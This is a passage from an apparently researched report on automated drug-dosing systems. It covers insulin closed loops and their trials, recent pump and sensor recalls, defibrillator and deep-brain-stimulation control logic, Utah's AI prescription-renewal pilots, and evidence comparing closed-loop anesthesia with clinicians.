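Some of the decisions may not have been mistakes. The first situation accounts for nearly three-quarters of the clinicians' total, and clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, perhaps because they judged that those patients could tolerate it. The records also include some people near the end of life, for whom clinicians had stopped active treatment. Beating clinicians on this count may therefore partly mean disagreeing with decisions they made for good reasons.

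A penalty also doesn't stop the policy from recommending a dangerous dose if the dose's estimated value is high enough, and these estimates are least reliable for rarely used doses. A fixed limit outside the policy could block all 18,929 recommendations, but it would have to allow exceptions. After some brain hemorrhages, for example, doctors use vasopressors to keep blood pressure abnormally high.

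## Automated insulin delivery and the danger of stopping

Insulin loops control a pump, which the morphine and sepsis policies never did. The loops set the dose every few minutes while the people wearing them work, eat and sleep with no clinician nearby.

Diabetes suits automation unusually well. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they have to take it for life. The system controls glucose, which a sensor under the skin can estimate every five minutes, whereas a system that delivers opioids has only a proxy for pain to work from. Doctors broadly agree on a target glucose range of 70 to 180 mg/dL. The pump is small enough to wear, and anyone who doubts the sensor can check its reading with a finger-prick test.

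Connecting these parts still took years. The review *Diabetes Technology* describes two randomized hospital trials between 2008 and 2011 in which staff copied every sensor reading into the controller and typed every dose into the pump. The first randomized crossover trial to automate the whole chain appeared in 2012. It enrolled 38 patients, who stayed in a clinical setting with a laptop wired to the sensor and the pump. Control-IQ, which people could wear at home, went on sale in the United States in January 2020.

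### One control cycle

Tandem Diabetes Care developed Control-IQ, an engineered controller, from work at the University of Virginia. It predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, adjusts the background insulin and gives extra correction doses by itself, according to Tandem's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared as World’s First and Only Tubeless AID*. The example below uses invented numbers and a simplified rule, but the steps are typical.

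Suppose the sensor reads 190 mg/dL and glucose is rising by 1 mg/dL a minute. A straight-line forecast gives 220 in half an hour. If the target is 110 and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50, lowering it from 220 to 110 takes 110/50, or 2.2 units. Real controllers forecast with a model of the patient that also accounts for recent insulin and announced food.

Some of that insulin may already be in the body. If the person took 3 units with lunch and the software estimates that 40% has yet to act, 1.2 units are still active and only 1.0 more is needed. The forecast could be wrong, and the pump can't take insulin back, so a cautious controller gives part of the dose now and reconsiders at the next reading. With a share of 60%, it gives 0.6 units. The rule is

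correction = share × ((predicted glucose − target) / drop per unit − insulin still active)

Five minutes later, the software counts the new 0.6 units as active too. If the forecast hasn't changed, 0.4 units are still needed, and the controller gives 60% of that, or 0.24 units, then about 0.1 units at the next reading. Each dose is smaller than the last, and their total approaches 1.0 unit. A controller that ignored active insulin would give 60% of 2.2 units at every reading, or nearly 4 units in three readings, before the first dose had begun to work.

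When the controller predicts low glucose, it reduces or stops background insulin. It has no other way to raise glucose, so it has to act before the level drops too low.

The software estimates active insulin by adding up what it has told the pump to deliver and assuming a standard rate of decay, because nothing in the system measures insulin in the body. If a user injects insulin with a syringe, the estimate is too low, and Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi System with Control-IQ+ Technology* warns that the system may then deliver too much. If insulin leaks out before it reaches the body, the estimate is too high, and the controller delivers less to account for insulin that the person never received.

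### Why users still announce meals

Meals are hard for this controller because they need large doses early. If someone eats 60 grams of carbohydrate and needs a unit of insulin for every 10 grams, the dose is 6 units, ten times the correction in the example. It works best if delivered before the food raises glucose, but a controller that relies only on the sensor would have to detect a meal from the first few rising readings. If it delivered all 6 units when the person had not eaten, the dose would be enough to lower glucose by 300 mg/dL. An overdose of that size can cause severe and sometimes fatal hypoglycemia.

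Most systems therefore require the user to enter the carbohydrates in a meal. The pump gives a dose for the meal, and the loop corrects any remaining error in glucose. Engineers call this a hybrid closed loop. The need to count carbohydrates excludes some people, and Tandem states in its safety information that its pump isn't meant for anyone who can't demonstrate adequate carbohydrate counting.

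A system can instead use machine learning to try to detect the meal. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) added a neural network to a model predictive controller and tested the system in a randomized crossover trial with unannounced meals. The network detected 83.3% of meals, on average 25.9 minutes after they began, and 16.6% of its detections were false. At those rates, the system would miss one meal every two days for a person who eats three meals a day, and would give a meal dose without a meal about as often. The harm from an unneeded dose depends on its size, so a designer can reduce it by having the system give only part of the estimated amount. The delay is harder to fix, because insulin given 26 minutes into a meal takes another 10 to 15 minutes to begin working, and by then glucose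 may have been rising for half an hour.

Companies are nevertheless trying to remove the need for users to announce meals. Beta Bionics (2026), which makes the iLet pump, is developing an algorithm whose only required input is the user's body weight when the pump is set up. The company planned to start a pivotal trial of the algorithm in the last quarter of 2026.

### What the trials of Control-IQ found

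The best-known test of Control-IQ is the International Diabetes Closed Loop (iDCL) trial, which randomized 168 people aged 14 or over and followed them for six months. One group used Control-IQ and the other used a pump and a sensor with no loop connecting them, so the comparison mostly measured the effect of automation rather than of better equipment.

The review *New closed-loop insulin systems* describes a trial of 168 people in which time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with the loop, a gain of 2 hours and 24 minutes a day, and stayed at 59% without it. The loop group also spent less time with low glucose and had better results on HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. Everyone completed the trial, which is rare for a study of a device worn day and night.

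The published trial report recorded no severe hypoglycemia in either group and one case of diabetic ketoacidosis, in the loop group. In ketoacidosis, the body has far too little insulin, so it burns fat instead of glucose and produces acids that can kill. A single case can't show whether the loop raised or lowered the risk. The trial covered only 84 person-years, so an event that affects one person in a hundred each year would be expected about once.

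Later trials gave similar results for glucose. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomized trials and found 11.75 percentage points more time in range (95% confidence interval 9.54 to 13.97). Daytime hypoglycemia didn't fall significantly, so most of the daytime benefit came from fewer highs. *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation* describes a 13-week trial of 102 children aged two to six. The 68 children on Control-IQ had two episodes of severe hypoglycemia and the 34 on standard care had one, which is the same rate. The only case of ketoacidosis was in the loop group, as in the iDCL trial. This pattern is suggestive, but with only two cases, and about twice as many people on the loop as off it in each trial, it could easily be chance.

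To study rare events, researchers have followed larger groups without a control arm. *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology Is Associated with a Lower Rate* followed users for a year and found lower rates of severe hypoglycemia and ketoacidosis than in historical data. The historical data are a weak comparison because sensors and insulins improved over the same years, and some of the older figures come from the long follow-up of a diabetes trial that began in the 1980s. Still, the study makes it unlikely that the closed loop causes a large increase in either emergency.

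People also leave the automation on. Breton and Kovatchev (2021), in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, found that, among 9,451 users, the median user had it running 94.2% of the time. They included only people who had uploaded more than a year of data, which leaves out anyone who gave up. Even in this group, the median user spent about 1.4 hours a day without automation, so people who rely on a loop still need to know how to manage without it.

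### A neural network that copies a controller

Engineers wrote Control-IQ's rules. The University of Virginia group that developed its forerunner also built the neural-network controller mentioned earlier, which kept glucose in range 86% of the time, compared with 87% for an engineered controller.

The researchers trained the network to copy a model predictive controller rather than to learn doses from patients' outcomes. They gave it the same inputs as the controller and adjusted it until its doses matched. This avoids most of the problems with hospital records. The controller can supply the right answer for any situation, including rare ones, so the network doesn't have to estimate the effects of doses that nobody gave. The method also needs no reward function, which could be badly specified, and differences in how sick patients were can't bias the training.

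Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes tested both versions at a hotel, keeping to their daily routines as far as possible. UVA School of Medicine's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) reports 20 hours of use, so the difference of one percentage point is about 12 minutes. The network needed a sixth of the computation, which matters because a pump has a small processor and battery.

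The trial shows that a network can reproduce an engineer's controller closely enough to keep people in range for a day. It doesn't show that learning improves dosing, since a perfect copy would do exactly as well as the original. Nor does it say much about rare errors. Fifteen people for 20 hours is 300 hours, or 3,600 decisions at one every five minutes. Even if every one of them was sound, the true rate of dangerous decisions could be as high as one in 1,200, which for a single user is one every four days. (This assumes independent errors, so the real uncertainty is larger.)

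Training a network to copy a model predictive controller also doesn't preserve the controller's guarantees. An engineer can find the line in the controller that forbids a dose above some limit. The network has only learned to imitate the controller's doses, and may exceed the limit when its inputs are unlike those in its training. A separate limit on the dose would solve this particular problem.

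Boris Kovatchev, who directs the Virginia center, hopes that the network will later learn from its wearer's data. Once it departs from the controller it copied, the earlier close match between the two would no longer be evidence that its doses are safe.

#### The 2025 pilot

A newer version, AIDANET, is meant to work without meal announcements. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that AIDANET's network takes up 11 kilobytes, compared with about 3,500 for the previous one. In a test on past data, 99% of its small doses were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's, and none deviated when glucose was below 70.

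If one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, an error of 0.0317 units changes it by 1.6 mg/dL, which is trivial. But twelve such errors in the same direction would add up to 19 mg/dL every hour, and the 99% figure doesn't rule this out. The remaining 1% comes to about three doses a day. Below 70 mg/dL, the right dose is usually zero, so the perfect match there is less impressive than it sounds. Overdoses begin earlier, when glucose is still normal and falling.

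Six adults then used AIDANET for a week of ordinary life and their usual commercial closed-loop systems for another week, in random order. Time in range was 66.4% with AIDANET and 63.3% with the usual systems, according to *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025). Time below 70 mg/dL was 1.6% with AIDANET (about 23 minutes a day) and 0.9% with the usual systems (about 13 minutes). There were no serious adverse events.

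With six people, neither difference means much. On one day of the AIDANET week, participants counted carbohydrates, which should help, yet time in range was only 57.1%. On another, they used a simplified meal button and it was 70.5%. This day-to-day swing is larger than the difference between the two systems. Still, matching a commercial loop mostly without meal announcements would be a real gain if a larger trial confirmed it, and the researchers call for one.

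### When the pump stops by mistake

Other parts of the loop can fail besides the dosing algorithm. The table lists four recent faults, all in engineered products, and the injuries manufacturers had reported.

| Product | Fault | Reported by | Serious injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem Mobi pump | Detects a blockage that isn't there and suspends insulin | October 28, 2026 | 1,248 | 0 |
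| Omnipod 5 | Tear in the tubing inside the pod | April 17, 2026 | 476 | 0 |
| Omnipod 5, DASH and Eros | Tear in the cannula just above the skin | May 20, 2026 | 24 | 0 |
| FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus sensors | Read too low | November 14, 2025 | 736 | 7 |

Some Tandem Mobi insulin pumps falsely detected an occlusion, a blockage that keeps insulin from flowing. When this happens, the pump automatically suspends insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and resumes delivery, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), which relays the FDA's announcement. The agency put the recall in its most serious class. Tandem recommended removing the affected pumps from use and sent new instructions to owners of the others.

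Stopping the pump makes sense if the blockage is real, because no insulin is getting through anyway and continued pumping builds up pressure that could release a sudden dose when the line clears. But if the line is clear, stopping the pump cuts off the insulin and causes the problem the alarm is meant to report. The controller may compute a larger dose as glucose rises, but the pump won't deliver it.

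A person has to restart the pump, so the harm depends on how soon someone hears the alarm. That may take a minute during the day, but a heavy sleeper could go without insulin for most of the night. Repeated false alarms also give users a reason to stop taking the alarm seriously.

Two other Tandem faults could also stop insulin delivery. Software on some Mobi pumps falsely detected a failure of the vibration motor, which buzzes to alert the user. This error, which FDA calls a false motor failure, could make the pump stop delivering insulin and lose contact with the glucose sensor, although the vibration motor plays no part in delivering insulin. Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction* reported more than 17,700 affected pumps and four serious injuries. On some of the company's t:slim X2 pumps, faulty speakers silenced the audible alerts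 and made the pump stop infusing, according to Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026). The speaker fault therefore cut off insulin without an audible warning, although there is a case for not letting a pump run if it can't warn its user. FDA reported that Tandem would add persistent vibration alerts.

### When the pump runs and the insulin leaks

The Omnipod is an insulin pump that sticks to the skin and has no external tubing. In some lots, a small tear let insulin leak inside the pod. The user may get an alarm, but FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* notice warns that the leak can go unnoticed and that wearing several affected pods in a row raises the risk. Insulet, the manufacturer, wrote to customers in March 2026 and again in April, when it added more lots and made clear that users may not be able to detect the defect. In a separate fault, the tear was in the cannula,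 the thin tube that enters the body, and insulin leaked outside the pod. FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* notice for that fault lists wetness on the skin and the smell of insulin as possible signs.

These faults are mechanical, and no software made a wrong decision. The Omnipod could miss a real failure, whereas the Mobi detected one that hadn't happened.

Feedback can make a small leak harder to notice, because the controller makes up for the lost insulin as it would for a worn pump. The user sees an acceptable glucose reading and perhaps a higher daily insulin total. The controller can't make up for a larger leak, partly because it counts the lost insulin as active and limits further delivery. The user can't identify a leak from rising glucose alone, since an illness or an unannounced meal can produce the same sensor readings. In automated mode, the Omnipod 5 may eventually alert the user that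 it has restricted delivery and ask them to investigate, but the FDA warns that a leak can occur without any alert.

### When the sensor reads too low

Some of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors gave glucose readings that were too low, and FDA linked 736 serious injuries and seven deaths to the issue. The danger the agency described came from people's decisions, because someone who trusts a false low reading may eat carbohydrates they don't need, or skip or delay insulin.

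A closed loop would make the second of those mistakes automatically, cutting the insulin at each reading and holding the true glucose too high by the size of the error. The alert doesn't report how many of the injured people used a loop, so it is evidence about the danger of such readings but not about automation. With a loop, a person who feels thirsty and unwell has no chance to doubt the number before the system withholds insulin, though the loop also won't prompt anyone to drink juice they don't need.

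Software defects can also cause wrong doses when the sensor readings are accurate. An FDA record covers 85 pumps whose Control-IQ+ software could misread the glucose trend after a gap in the sensor data and give too much or too little insulin. A defect in other versions could trigger an unexpected automatic correction dose and cause hypoglycemia, according to a copy of the enforcement report on ItsRecalled. The FDA put that defect in a lower recall class, used when it considers serious harm a remote possibility.

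### What injury reports can't tell

The table cannot be used to rank these products, because an injury rate depends on how many people were exposed and for how long, and the notices give only the injuries. The four serious injuries among 17,700 Mobi pumps with the motor fault come closest to a rate, but nobody knows how many of those pumps had malfunctioned or how many injuries went unreported.

The reports don't prove that a device caused the harm either. People with type 1 diabetes sometimes develop dangerously high glucose even when their pump works properly, and someone may file a report because the pump was on a recall list. Publicity also affects the count. FOX 4's *FDA* reported that by January 7, 2026, the figure for the Libre sensors had risen from 736 serious injuries to 860, with deaths still at seven. Abbott had written to its customers between the two counts. Some of the 124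 additional injuries may have been new, and others may have been older ones that people reported only after the letter.

The reports show many suspected cases in which these failures reached patients. Most of the pump faults led to too little insulin, so a safety review that looked only for overdoses would have missed them.

### No single safe state

Engineers plan for faults by giving a machine a safe state, which it enters when it detects that something is wrong. For many machines the safe state is to switch off, but for a drug pump it depends on the drug.

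Stopping an opioid usually lowers the danger. The patient may be in pain, but breathing tends to recover as the drug wears off, which is why the Singapore morphine pump can reasonably pause after 15 seconds without a reading. If a lot of the drug has accumulated, breathing may not recover soon enough, so a patient who has stopped breathing needs help in addition to having the pump stopped.

An insulin pump that stopped whenever its sensor lost contact would be dangerous. Sensors lose contact now and then, and pumps normally carry only fast-acting insulin, so the body has no slow-acting reserve. If the infusion stops, ketoacidosis can develop within hours. Stopping a drug that maintains blood pressure leaves even less time to respond. Many of these drugs wear off within minutes, and a patient in shock may collapse before a nurse reaches the bed.

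The right response also depends on the fault. If a sensor drops out, the pump can go back to a fixed background rate, as a pump without a loop would. The FDA record on the trend error includes advice for users to turn off the automation and let the pump follow its programmed profile. If the pump has been giving too much insulin, stopping is right, at least for a while. If the tubing is blocked or torn, no software setting will help, and the person needs a new pod or a syringe.

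The length of an interruption also matters. Tandem's pump lets users disconnect for a shower, and a short break does little harm, but the same interruption becomes an emergency if it lasts all night. A system therefore needs a plan for when a suspension that is safe for twenty minutes lasts longer. The Mobi relied on its user to act.

The threshold rule for dosing also applies to stopping. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unnecessary stop during the night has a harm of 20, and that continuing to pump against a real blockage while an alarm sounds has a harm of 5. The pump should then stop only if the probability of a blockage is above 20/25, or 80%. A false alarm does far less harm than an unnecessary stop, so the alarm can sound at a much lower probability. Using the same threshold for both would make the pump either warn too late or stop too often.

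For a blood-pressure drug, the better fallback may be to hold the last rate and sound an alarm. But if the last rate was faulty, the pump keeps giving the wrong dose to a patient who can't tolerate too much or too little.

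## Automatic decisions in defibrillators, brain stimulators and prescribing software

People who wear an insulin pump can look up the dose it gave. Other automatic decisions are embedded, meaning that a device or an office workflow makes them and people see only the effect. Someone with an implanted defibrillator feels the shock but doesn't see the classification that triggered it. A patient who renews a prescription gets the same pills whether or not a doctor checked the request.

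The defibrillators and brain stimulators in routine use mostly follow written rules. The prescribing software uses generative AI and is still in a pilot.

### How a defibrillator decides to shock

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) treats dangerously fast rhythms in the heart's lower chambers, which can stop the heart from pumping blood. A wire in the heart senses each beat, and the device counts the beat as fast if the time since the last one is shorter than a limit the cardiologist has set. When enough recent beats are fast (18 of the last 24 under one standard setting), the device classifies the rhythm as dangerous. Many models also check the shape of the electrical signal, because rhythms from the upper chambers can be just as fast but seldom need a shock.

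The device often first tries antitachycardia pacing, a burst of small, rapid pulses that can painlessly interrupt the abnormal rhythm. If the abnormal rhythm continues, the device charges a capacitor, delivers a shock and measures the rhythm again.

An ICD can mistake a harmless fast rhythm, or electrical noise from a damaged wire, for a dangerous rhythm. *Closed‐Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management* (AbuBaha, Barqawi and colleagues, 2026) reviews successful trials of ways to reduce these mistakes. In MADIT-RIT, a trial of 1,500 patients, cardiologists set some devices to treat only faster rhythms and others to wait longer before treating. About 4% of patients with these settings received inappropriate treatment, compared with 20% of those with conventional settings. These figures include needless pacing, so the percentages who received a needless shock were lower.

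The risk of death was 55% lower with the higher rate limit than with conventional settings, although treating fewer rhythms could have raised it. The 55% figure does not apply to the longer delay.

ADVANCE III tested the delay in 1,902 patients by comparing devices that required 18 fast beats out of 24 with devices that required 30 out of 40. At 200 beats a minute, the longer rule adds at least 12 beats, or 3.6 seconds. It reduced inappropriate shocks from 11.6 to 5.1 per 100 patient-years, or about one for every 20 years that a patient has the device, with no increase in fainting or deaths. (The reported rate ratio of 0.55 implies a reduction of 45%, while the raw rates imply 56%.)

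Waiting helps because some fast rhythms stop by themselves. Pacing before resorting to a shock also helps. In PainFREE Rx II, a trial of 634 patients, pacing ended roughly 70% of episodes of fast rhythm from the heart's lower chambers without a shock. In all three trials, the improvement came from changing when and how the device acts, without a more accurate classifier.

### What a learned classifier would change

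Engineers chose the features that today's ICDs use to judge a rhythm. A neural network can instead learn features from the raw signal. AbuBaha and colleagues cite one that matched cardiologists at classifying rhythms from a single-lead electrocardiogram. In an ICD, such a network might recognize a fast but harmless rhythm and avoid a shock, however long the rhythm lasted. It might also adjust the detection limits and timing to each patient.

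So far the evidence comes mostly from past recordings. Many were taken from the skin, whereas an ICD reads signals from inside the heart, so a network's accuracy may not carry over. The network would also have to run for years on a small battery. If it recognized rhythms less well in patients from groups that were rare in its training data, they would get more needless shocks or miss more treatments they needed.

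AbuBaha and colleagues recommend that a learned policy should only propose actions, and that a supervisor built from validated rules should veto any action outside approved limits. This would prevent pacing at a forbidden rate, but it wouldn't stop an unnecessary shock of permitted strength, because the network determines whether the patient needs a shock. A veto also can't deliver a shock that the network wrongly withheld. To deliver those shocks, the old detection rules would have to keep running alongside the network and be able to trigger a shock themselves, which would bring back some of the unnecessary shocks.

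### Brain stimulation that adjusts itself

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses from an electrode in the brain. Conventional stimulators give the same current all day, although symptoms vary with medication, sleep and activity. An adaptive stimulator also records brain activity through the electrode. It usually tracks beta waves, at about 13 to 30 cycles per second, which tend to be stronger when the patient is stiff and slow.

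In one common design, the clinician sets two thresholds for the beta signal. The device gradually raises the current when the signal is above the upper threshold, lowers it when the signal is below the lower one, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The clinician also sets a minimum and a maximum current, such as 2.0 and 3.5 milliamps, and the device keeps the current within that range whatever the signal.

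Beta activity, like a nociception index, is a proxy. It tracks stiffness and slowness better than tremor, and movement or the heartbeat can distort the recording. A falsely low signal would reduce the current and let symptoms return, but the patient would still receive the minimum stimulation. A well-chosen minimum therefore gives the stimulator a safe state, which an insulin pump lacks once it stops delivering insulin.

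The FDA approved Medtronic's adaptive system for Parkinson's disease in February 2025. NeuroPace's implant for epilepsy has been on the US market since 2013. It detects patterns of activity that a clinician has selected and responds with short bursts of stimulation. A clinician sets the limits of both systems.

### Utah's automated prescription renewals

The company Doctronic is testing software in Utah that is meant to eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Utah waived the legal requirements that prevented this, and the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

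The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the renewal procedure. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national record of prescriptions, and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and changes in health. It then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug or change a dose.

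The list has about 190 drugs, including treatments for blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The agreement bars controlled substances, which rules out opioids, but the list includes the painkillers ibuprofen, naproxen, celecoxib and ketorolac. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* is therefore only partly right in reporting that the pilot excludes pain management drugs. US labeling limits ketorolac tablets to five days because of risks such as bleeding, while the shortest renewal is 30 days. Ketorolac also comes as eye drops, and the list doesn't specify the form.

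#### Who reviews the renewals

HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a second Utah pilot, run by Nolla Health, in which software writes first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. As in the first pilot, doctors' involvement shrinks in three stages.

| Doctor's role | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
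| Reviews every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Reviews every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Checks a sample each month | 5–10% | At least 10% |

Other accounts of the Doctronic pilot differ. Becker's Hospital Review reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, a much larger test. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would check only 10% of cases in the second stage. If so, doctors would review about 100 of those 1,000 patients instead of all of them.

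In October 2026 a doctor still had to approve every prescription renewal from Doctronic's software, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), although early headlines had described renewals without a doctor. The software was therefore still an advisory system, and its results come from that stage.

#### What the first results show

In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. A second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, and Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. Doctors considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

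Out of 100 requests, the software would renew 72, including about two that neither doctor would endorse. It would also refer about nine patients to a doctor unnecessarily.

The 97% agreement rate is biased upward because the second doctor saw only renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

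The doctors judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If the software did not include a question about a symptom, they might not know that anything was missing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a Surescripts record may leave out, including recent laboratory results, blood pressure and new diagnoses. A patient could develop kidney disease that makes the usual dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, unsafe, while the record shows only regular refills.

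The Office replies that people often renew prescriptions with just as little information. Utah pharmacists, for instance, can already give an emergency refill, usually for up to 30 days, from their own records. But the Office concedes that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. It recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their full medical records.

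The memorandum is less convincing on the choice of drugs. It says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, then asks for laboratory results before the software renews certain blood thinners. It also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, from the list. HealthDay reports that the state has since dropped two drugs from it.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that, about three months into the pilot, it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its software and doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. An outside team that tried to misuse the software found potential vulnerabilities, though the Office thought they were unlikely to harm typical users.

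#### Objections from doctors

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the software was in use, and it argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment. The state refused, and officials pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was approving every renewal. This answers the objection only for the first stage, because the pilot is meant to progress to renewals that a doctor does not individually approve.

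Responsibility for mistakes is also unsettled. Doctronic's terms of service said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The policy office asked the company to delete the first clause and not apply the cap to renewals. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the software. Michelle Mello of Stanford still finds the contract unclear about who is accountable if a patient is injured, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. She also warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than the system first received.

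Such changes could affect safety even if the list of drugs stays the same. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would spare some patients an unnecessary referral, but simply lowering the approval threshold would also let through more renewals that doctors would have questioned. The policy office said it was in no rush to make the software less cautious.

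### When acting without approval is justified

The table compares these decisions with an opioid pump that doses patients on a ward from a predicted pain score.

| Decision | Time for review | Can someone undo it? | How visible is an error? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defibrillator shock | Seconds | No, and a missed rhythm can kill | A needless shock is obvious, but a missed rhythm may show only as a collapse | Usually nobody at the time; a clinician can reprogram the device later |
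| Change in brain stimulation | Seconds to minutes | Mostly, since the effects fade | The patient may blame the disease or the medication | The patient, with a handheld controller, or the clinic |
| Prescription renewal | Hours to days | Yes, until the patient takes the pills | Low, because the bottle looks normal | The pharmacist, the patient or a doctor |
| Opioid dose on a ward | Minutes | Only if someone notices in time | Low in a sleeping patient | A nurse, if one is nearby |

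Lack of time is the best reason to let a device act without approval. A patient with a dangerous heart rhythm may be unconscious within seconds, so the cardiologist approves the defibrillator's rules in advance. Even so, the trials support using whatever time there is, because a few more seconds of observation prevented many needless shocks. Automatic brain stimulation is easier to justify because each change is small, reversible and within limits the clinician has set, so approving every one would add work and very little safety.

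Neither urgency nor reversibility justifies renewing prescriptions without a doctor, since a doctor usually has time to review the request and the wrong pill can cause an irreversible bleed. Supporters point to the harm from missed medication, which researchers have linked to about 125,000 US deaths a year. But much of the convenience comes from software that takes requests at any hour and collects the medical history, and patients would still have that software if a doctor approved each renewal. Removing the doctor saves the doctor time and shortens the patient's wait. The pilot would have to show that these savings improve patients' health, and after three months the policy office had no robust evidence of benefit.

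Errors in renewals are also hard to see. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic doesn't alert the doctor who wrote the original prescription, although the renewal does appear in Surescripts. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and can refer it to a doctor, but they may not know about a new diagnosis either. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous and doctors check 10% at random, they will see about one dangerous renewal for every 10,000 issued, and by then nine others will probably have gone unreviewed.

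Acne creams are a better place to start. They aren't urgent either, but their usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, which patients can see and which usually improve when they stop using the cream.

The opioid pump is harder to justify than any of these systems. Its errors can be both fatal and hard to see, and a patient in pain, unlike one with a dangerous heart rhythm, can wait a few minutes for a nurse. A ward where no nurse can come in that time is a poor place for an unsupervised opioid pump, because nobody would be there to help if the patient stopped breathing.

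## How automated dosing compares with clinicians

Clinicians make dosing errors too, so the case for a closed loop depends partly on whether it doses better than they do. A loop might keep a signal closer to its target, use less drug, wake patients sooner or harm fewer of them, but doing one doesn't guarantee the others. The comparison also depends on the patients and on whether the clinician is free to watch the pump or has other work to do.

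Nearly all the evidence on automated anesthesia comes from trials of engineered controllers during general anesthesia, with an anesthesiologist in the room. The trials therefore compare supervised closed-loop dosing with manual dosing, and don't show how a controller would perform unsupervised.

### Pooled results from the operating room

Most of these loops control the sedative propofol using the bispectral index (BIS), a number from 0 to 100 that a monitor computes from the EEG. Lower values mean deeper unconsciousness, and the usual target range for surgery is 40 to 60.

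The newest meta-analysis, by Felippe and others, pooled 17 trials with 1,898 patients. Eichhorn (2026) reports in *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* that the loops kept BIS within 10 points of the target for 17.6% more of the time than manual dosing did, or about 21 minutes in a two-hour operation. The time with a BIS above 60, when a patient may be too lightly anesthetized, didn't change. Medical Dialogues adds in *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?* that time below 40 fell by 17.2%, so nearly all the improvement seems to have come from avoiding anesthesia that was too deep. Patients had their breathing tubes out 1.7 minutes sooner with the loops, but received about the same total propofol and the same amount of medication to raise their blood pressure under either method.

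Older reviews found similar results. *Closed-Loop Delivery Systems Versus Manually Controlled Administration of Total IV Anesthesia* (Greco, 2017) reports that, across 12 trials with 1,284 patients, closed-loop systems increased time on target by about 15 percentage points and patients recovered about 1.6 minutes faster. The systems used less propofol to induce anesthesia, but not less overall. *Clinical Performance and Safety of Closed-Loop Systems* (2017) covered 36 trials in several fields. Its confidence intervals for the increase in time on target were 12 to 23 percentage points in anesthesia, 12 to 31 in diabetes and 2 to 23 in mechanical ventilation. The anesthesia reviews could draw on some of the same trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

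Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann (2024), in *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, are more cautious. They judged most of their 32 trials to be at moderate or high risk of bias, and the certainty of the evidence to be low or very low for most outcomes. Patients recovered from propofol 1.3 minutes faster with closed-loop control. The benefit was larger for some other drugs. Patients recovered from muscle relaxants 9 minutes faster, and those on noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, spent 15 percentage points less time outside their pressure target. But trials of such drugs are small. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, a 2026 meta-analysis, could pool only six trials with 215 patients, and only one trial was in intensive care.

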